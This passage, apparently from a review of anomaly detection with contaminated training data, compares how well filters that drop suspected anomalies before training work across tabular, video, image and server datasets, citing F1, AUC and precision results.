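| Chae and colleagues, averages over products | 5% | no | 12 | 0 |
| Chae and colleagues, single products | 5% | no | 89 | 73 |

In Qiu and colleagues' tabular tests, five of the ten failures are ties. The other five are small losses, the largest of which is 2.9 points of F1 on a mammography dataset. In four of these five, blind training had an F1 of 22 or less, so the detector had little ability to find the hidden anomalies. But dropping suspects can help even a weak detector. On musk, a dataset of molecules, it raised one detector's F1 from 6 to 100.

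The losses are larger on video and on two of Livernoche and colleagues' datasets, letter and backdoor. On video and letter, the filters probably dropped mostly normal examples.

Some failures occur because the method doesn't suit the data. Ulmer and colleagues' method more than halved the autoencoder's average precision on the truck data, and the robust deep autoencoder did the same on the server data, but both did better than the plain autoencoder on the ship data.

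Filtering also tends to help little or do harm when the detector already tolerates contamination. McIntosh and Albu's filter made two such detectors, SoftPatch and FUN-AD, worse. It raised the AUC of a third, InReaCh, only from 85.5 to 86.2, far below the 98.3 that PatchCore reaches with the same filter.
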